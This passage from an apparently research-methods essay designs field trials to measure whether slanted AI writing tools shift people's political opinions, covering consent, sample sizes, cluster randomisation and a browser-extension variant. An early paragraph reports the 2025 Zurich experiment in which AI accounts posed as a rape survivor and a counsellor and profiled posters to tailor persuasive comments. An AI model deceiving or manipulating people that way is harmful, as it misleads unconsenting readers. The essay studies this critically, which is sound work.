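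Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) give that last argument some support in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They found that people often disapprove of randomly comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. But this defence works only if both versions are acceptable, and it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't have asked for volunteers, as it did in 2020.

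The experiment behind the 2025 Reddit controversy involved much more deception. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments over several months in r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a model to guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailor the argument accordingly. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

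The moderators objected to the false identities and the profiling, and said the comments broke their rule against undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers replied that informing participants would have ruined the test. They said they had read each comment before posting it, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be in realistic conditions. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its members.

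The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish, so the experiment deceived people without producing a published finding. A writing-tool trial wouldn't need invented identities, but its researchers could make the same mistake of assuming that an important question excuses them from asking permission.

### Adding slant or taking it away

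A trial could give one group a tool that researchers have deliberately slanted. This would probably produce a larger effect that is easier to detect. But the researchers would be trying to move people's political opinions in a direction they had chosen, and because debriefing failed in the laboratory, they couldn't promise to undo any change.

The harm could also be larger than a small average effect suggests. In 2020 Facebook argued that its experiments couldn't change the election, partly because participants made up only about 0.1% of eligible voters. The cluster trial described earlier would give the tool to about 4.6 million people. Shifting their average answer to an evenly divided yes-or-no question by 0.01 s.d., or half a percentage point, would be equivalent to changing 23,000 people's answers.

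Reducing slant avoids most of this problem. The control group keeps the company's ordinary tool and the other group gets a corrected one, so nobody uses a more slanted tool than they otherwise would. This design also answers the more useful question, because it measures the effect of existing slant. Comparing two versions that the company already uses is nearly as easy to defend, if researchers test both for slant first. If one is much more slanted, they shouldn't give it to more people than would otherwise have had it.

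Reducing slant can still be controversial. One model turned a post calling climate change a hoax into a sincere warning. A corrected tool would preserve the original claim, and some people would object that the researchers were helping to spread misinformation. The researchers could avoid this dispute by choosing topics where people disagree mainly about values or policy, such as school uniforms or AI in schools.

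Deliberate slanting is easier to justify in a small study of volunteers whose text nobody else will read. Researchers could use such a study to test whether halving a tool's slant halves its effect.

### Writers who agree and readers who don't

Writers in a trial can give real consent. Researchers could tell them that they may get different versions of a writing tool, that the versions may word opinions differently, and that the company will record their drafts. They needn't name the topic or say which version each person has. In laboratory studies, warning people about bias didn't remove the shift in opinion, so these disclosures probably wouldn't ruin the experiment. They might make some people more careful, though, and those who refuse could differ from those who agree.

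Getting consent from everyone in a cluster trial is much harder. In the earlier example, each cluster has about 4,400 members, and the researchers survey 20 of them. Those 20 can consent to the survey and to the use of their records. If the company gives the tool only to volunteers, each cluster will have too few users to show what a full launch would do. A reasonable compromise is to limit such trials to tools the company would launch anyway, announce the trial publicly, and let people switch the tool off or keep their data out of the research.

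Readers have even less choice, because a person who scrolls past an edited post doesn't know that it belongs to an experiment and can't refuse to see it without leaving the site. US rules for federally supported research let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. A trial that reduces slant could plausibly qualify, because its readers would see less slanted text than usual. A trial that adds slant would have a much weaker case, since its readers would bear the risk without having agreed to it or even getting to use the tool.

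Labelling the edited posts would tell readers more but also change the experiment, because they might distrust a labelled post or scroll past it. If the platform already labels AI-assisted text, the trial should keep the labels in both groups. If it doesn't, the researchers could announce the trial to the whole site without marking individual posts. The surveyed readers could give separate permission for the company to record which posts they saw.

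## A complete trial, step by step

Suppose a social network is about to launch an "Improve my post" button for its 50 million American members, and the company lets outside researchers randomize the launch and gives them the records they need. The plan depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a strongly slanted tool on its users | 0.20 s.d. | The two tools in the 2023 laboratory study gave 0.22 and 0.19 |
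| Effect of ordinary slant, as a share of that | 0.25 | A gap of 20 points between the sides, instead of at least 80 |
| Participants who use the button on the issue being measured | 30% | A guess |
| Variance in final answers explained by the baseline survey | 70% | Several questions per issue, mostly on familiar issues |
| Correlation within clusters, after adjusting for the baseline | 0.01 | A guess |
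| Participants who finish the final survey | 75% | About the same as in the 2020 political ads experiment |

### The question, the issues and the timetable

The researchers want to know whether the slant in the company's usual version of the button changes what people believe. They compare that version with a corrected one that edits just as heavily but doesn't lean towards either side. The company hasn't offered the button in the country before, so all participants are new to it, although many will have used chatbots.

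The three issues are gun control, the death penalty and AI in schools. In tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models tended to move posts towards support for gun control. Including the death penalty would help to explain such a slant, because a generally positive tone would move posts towards support for both policies, while a liberal slant would move them towards gun control and away from the death penalty. AI in schools is a newer issue on which fewer people have settled views, but nobody has measured which way tools slant posts about it.

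Few people will post about all three issues, so in the baseline survey each participant names the one they would be most likely to post about. Their opinion on that issue becomes their main outcome. Once a week, the site invites them to post about it. The invitations make the trial less like ordinary use, but without them 30% uptake would be very optimistic.

The trial runs for twelve weeks in a year without a national election. Everyone then gets the corrected version, and the researchers survey the participants again eight weeks later. Any difference that remains between the groups' answers has lasted through eight weeks of everyone having the same tool.

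### Checking the slant before recruiting anyone

The researchers first collect 400 recent posts on each issue from the network, half from each side. This matches the largest samples that Tsirtsis and colleagues used. Each version of the button edits every post five times, and the researchers score the results from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

The scores should include edits that reverse a post's position, because some users will publish an edit without reading it closely. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these edits out of their main analysis but got similar results when they included them.

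If the gap between the two versions' edits of the same post has a standard deviation of 0.2 (another assumption), the interval around the average gap across 400 posts extends about 0.02 either side. The researchers go ahead with an issue only if the versions differ by at least 0.04 and the corrected one is within 0.02 of neutral. A panel of readers also rates a sample of the posts without knowing which version produced each one. Röttger and colleagues had readers judge paragraphs on 29 dimensions, but here readers need to rate only how strongly the writer supports the proposal.

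If fewer than two issues pass, the researchers stop. They can adjust the corrected version or choose other issues and try again, having spent very little. Without this check, they could spend millions of dollars comparing two tools that do the same thing.

### From the laboratory to the expected effect

Multiplying the first three assumptions gives the average effect on people who have the usual version, compared with people who have the corrected one:

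0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.015 s.d.

The first number is the least reliable because it comes from autocomplete, which often supplied the writer's ideas in the sessions that Bhat and colleagues studied. Someone who presses "Improve my post" has already decided what to say, so a rewriting tool could have a much smaller effect. The effect could also be larger after twelve weeks, since Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift grows with repeated exposure. A laboratory study of a rewriting tool would be a cheap way to improve this number before the trial.

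The formulas from earlier sections then give the number of people who must finish the final survey in each group:

15.7 ÷ 0.015² ≈ 69,800

69,800 × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 20,900 with the baseline survey

20,900 × (1 + 49 × 0.01) ≈ 31,200 with 50 people surveyed in each cluster

The two groups together need about 62,400 people. Allcott and colleagues analysed almost the same number, 62,831, in their political ads experiments on Facebook and Instagram, with the Facebook sample split three ways. Only 47,091 of those people finished the final survey, so the writing-tool trial would need about a third more completed surveys than the two experiments combined.

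The total is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the plan's assumptions | Expected effect | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 s.d. | 62,400 |
| Uptake is 15%, or the slant is half as strong | 0.0075 s.d. | 250,000 |
| Uptake is 60% | 0.030 s.d. | 15,600 |
| The baseline explains 50% of the variance | 0.015 s.d. | 104,000 |
| The within-cluster correlation is 0.02 | 0.015 s.d. | 82,900 |

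Halving the expected effect quadruples the sample. Better measurement helps, but getting more people to use the button helps far more.

### Assigning clusters and finding volunteers

The researchers divide the network into 1,250 clusters of about 40,000 members who tend to read one another's posts. They randomly give 625 clusters the usual version and 625 the corrected one. Assigning individuals would hide the effect on readers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes a similar criticism of the Meta feed experiment, which couldn't capture how a ranking algorithm changes what people post.

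In each cluster, 70 volunteers have to finish the trial. The researchers randomly assign 50 of them to get the button, like everyone else in the cluster, and 20 to go without it for the twelve weeks. Those 20 still read what their neighbours publish, so they show the effect of reading edited posts without writing any.

That makes 87,500 completed surveys, including those from the people without a button. At a 75% completion rate, about 117,000 people have to complete the baseline survey. Facebook invited 14.6 million users to the 2020 study, of whom 988,247 clicked, 193,880 consented and 75,276 completed the baseline survey. About one in 195 of those invited completed it, so at the same rate this trial needs nearly 23 million invitations.

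The researchers want people who post at least once a week. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 53% of the participants posted that often. If half the network's members do, 25 million people are eligible, and the trial has to invite almost all of them. A network half the size would be too small unless the researchers recruited more effectively. At the 2020 rates of $5 for the baseline survey and $20 for the final one, payments to participants would total about $2.3 million.

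### What the researchers register in advance

The company keeps the records described in the previous section for every participant, and the researchers run the same test drafts through both versions each week. Before the launch, they register these analyses in order.

1. Text. They score the edits that people saw and all the posts that participants published on their chosen issue, whether or not the button edited them. If the published posts differ in slant by less than 0.01, they won't treat a null result on opinion as evidence against persuasion.
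2. Writers. They compare people who have the usual button with people who have the corrected one. This is the main test, and they count an effect only if the 95% interval excludes zero. If the 90% interval lies entirely within 0.02 s.d. of zero, they conclude that any effect is too small to matter. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, 0.02 s.d. is one percentage point.
3. Readers. They make the same comparison among people without a button.
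4. Whole clusters. They estimate the effect on all members by combining the two results, on the assumption that people who seldom post respond like the participants without a button. They also check whether the difference is larger in clusters whose members mostly read each other.

The researchers also have to specify how they will adjust for the baseline. Allcott and colleagues committed beforehand to using a lasso, a type of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors. Their Facebook groups differed by chance on some characteristics at the start, which can happen even in large trials, and the adjustment reduced the resulting bias.

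The plan also needs a rule for stopping early. The 2020 researchers borrowed theirs from clinical trials, and it would have ended a treatment if it changed participants' welfare much more than expected. In this trial, the researchers could survey a tenth of the participants after six weeks and switch everyone to the corrected version if opinions differ by more than 0.10 s.d.

The company might also end the trial for its own reasons. Allcott and colleagues had planned to continue the ads experiment into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political ads on election day. The researchers should therefore register what they will do if the company withdraws the button early, for example after seven weeks.

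### How to read four possible results

The table gives invented differences between clusters with the usual version and clusters with the corrected one. A positive number means a shift in the direction the usual version leans. With this sample, the 95% interval is about ±0.010 s.d. for people with a button and ±0.015 s.d. for people without one.

| Result | Slant of posts (0 to 1) | Opinion of people with a button (s.d.) | Opinion of people without one (s.d.) |
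|---|---|---|---|
| Text changes but opinions don't | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Writers move | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| Readers move and writers don't differ from them | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Nothing moves | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 |

The button may change the opinions people express in their writing without changing the opinions they hold. Nyhan and colleagues found something similar on Facebook, where a large cut in posts from like-minded sources also reduced uncivil content but left attitudes much the same. In that case, the 90% interval for people with a button would lie well inside the margin of 0.02, so a company could reasonably conclude that launching the usual version has little effect on those people's opinions over twelve weeks.

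The result is less reassuring about the people who use the button. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.011 s.d., averaged across everyone who has the button. If only 30% of them use it, the effect on those users could be nearly 0.04 s.d. The edited posts could also mislead readers about what other people think, even if nobody changes their mind about the issue.

If writers' views shift, people with a button differ by 0.022 s.d. more than people without one. Dividing by the 30% who use it gives about 0.07 s.d. per user, assuming the button has no effect on people who ignore it. That is larger than the 0.05 s.d. the plan assumed, so the effect may have built up with use, or the estimate may be too high by chance. The follow-up would show whether the shift lasts.

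The researchers can also look at the two issues each person didn't choose. If writing is responsible, opinions on those should move less, because participants will have written about them less often.

A smaller effect would be harder to explain. If people with a button differed by 0.015 s.d. and people without one by 0.002, the first result would be significant, but the gap of 0.013 between them would not be, because its interval extends about 0.016 either side. The researchers would know that the usual version had moved the people who had it, but not whether it did so through their own writing or their neighbours' posts.

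If readers' opinions shift as much as writers', using the button adds nothing detectable to the effect of reading edited posts. A trial that assigned individuals would have missed the effect of reading. The full effect would probably be larger than 0.024 s.d., because people also read posts from outside their cluster. LinkedIn's clusters of about this size contained only 36% of members' connections.

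For the same reason, a null result for readers is weak evidence. The smallest detectable reader effect is 0.021 s.d., but in the earlier worked case, where 40% of reading was reserved for people's own clusters, the trial measured only 17% of the full effect. With that much leakage, the full effect would have to be about 0.12 s.d. for this trial to usually detect it. A workplace network with much less leakage would be better for detecting smaller reader effects.

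If the researchers find no effect, they check the logs to see why. The company may have updated one version so that the two became alike, which the weekly test drafts would reveal. Participants may have rejected the slanted edits, or hardly anyone may have pressed the button. If uptake was 5% instead of 30%, the expected effect was only 0.0025 s.d., and the trial had almost no chance of detecting it. The company would still learn that the launch had little effect on the people who had the button, but researchers would learn almost nothing about whether slanted edits persuade those who use them.

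### A cheaper trial with a browser extension

Researchers who can't get a company's help could run a smaller version themselves. They recruit frequent posters through a polling company and pay them to install a desktop browser extension that adds an "Improve my post" button to the site. The extension sends each draft to a model on the researchers' server, which returns a slanted or corrected edit, depending on the participant's group. The slanted version copies a commercial tool's instructions and typical slant. The researchers run the same audit first.

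With so few people, the researchers can't afford low uptake. They ask each participant to write one real post a week on their chosen issue and to try the button before publishing, although nobody has to accept the edit. If 90% do this, the expected effect is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.045 s.d. Because the researchers assign individuals, they don't need extra people to make up for clustering:

15.7 ÷ 0.045² × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 2,300 per group

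The trial needs about 4,650 people to finish, slightly fewer than the 4,965 who finished the X experiment, but most of those 4,965 never installed any software. Gauthier and colleagues contacted 13,265 panel members, and 784 ran the extension at the end of the first survey, for an extra $2. At that rate, about one in 17, and if 78% of those who agree stay to the end, the polling company would have to contact about 100,000 people. Higher pay should help, and the six-month ranking experiment on X, Facebook and Reddit recruited 9,386 people to use similar software. At $50 for each person who finishes, payments would come to about $230,000, a tenth of the cost of the large trial.

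The surveys, the twelve-week period and the follow-up would stay the same. At the end, the researchers would remove the button from both groups. They would learn whether people publish the slanted edits, whether regular use changes writers' opinions and whether any change lasts eight weeks. They would also have every draft and suggestion without depending on a company to supply them.

The researchers couldn't measure the effect on readers or on the network, because a few thousand participants' posts would be scattered among millions of other people's. They could show edited posts to a separate panel and measure whether its members change their minds, but this wouldn't show how opinions spread between people over several months.

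The researchers also couldn't measure the effect of an ordinary launch, because they would be paying people to try the button. They could multiply the effect on users by a company's usage figures to get a rough estimate for writers as a whole, but people who install research software and post from a computer may respond differently from everyone else. And if the company's button slanted text differently from the researchers' copy, the trial wouldn't measure the effect of the company's button.
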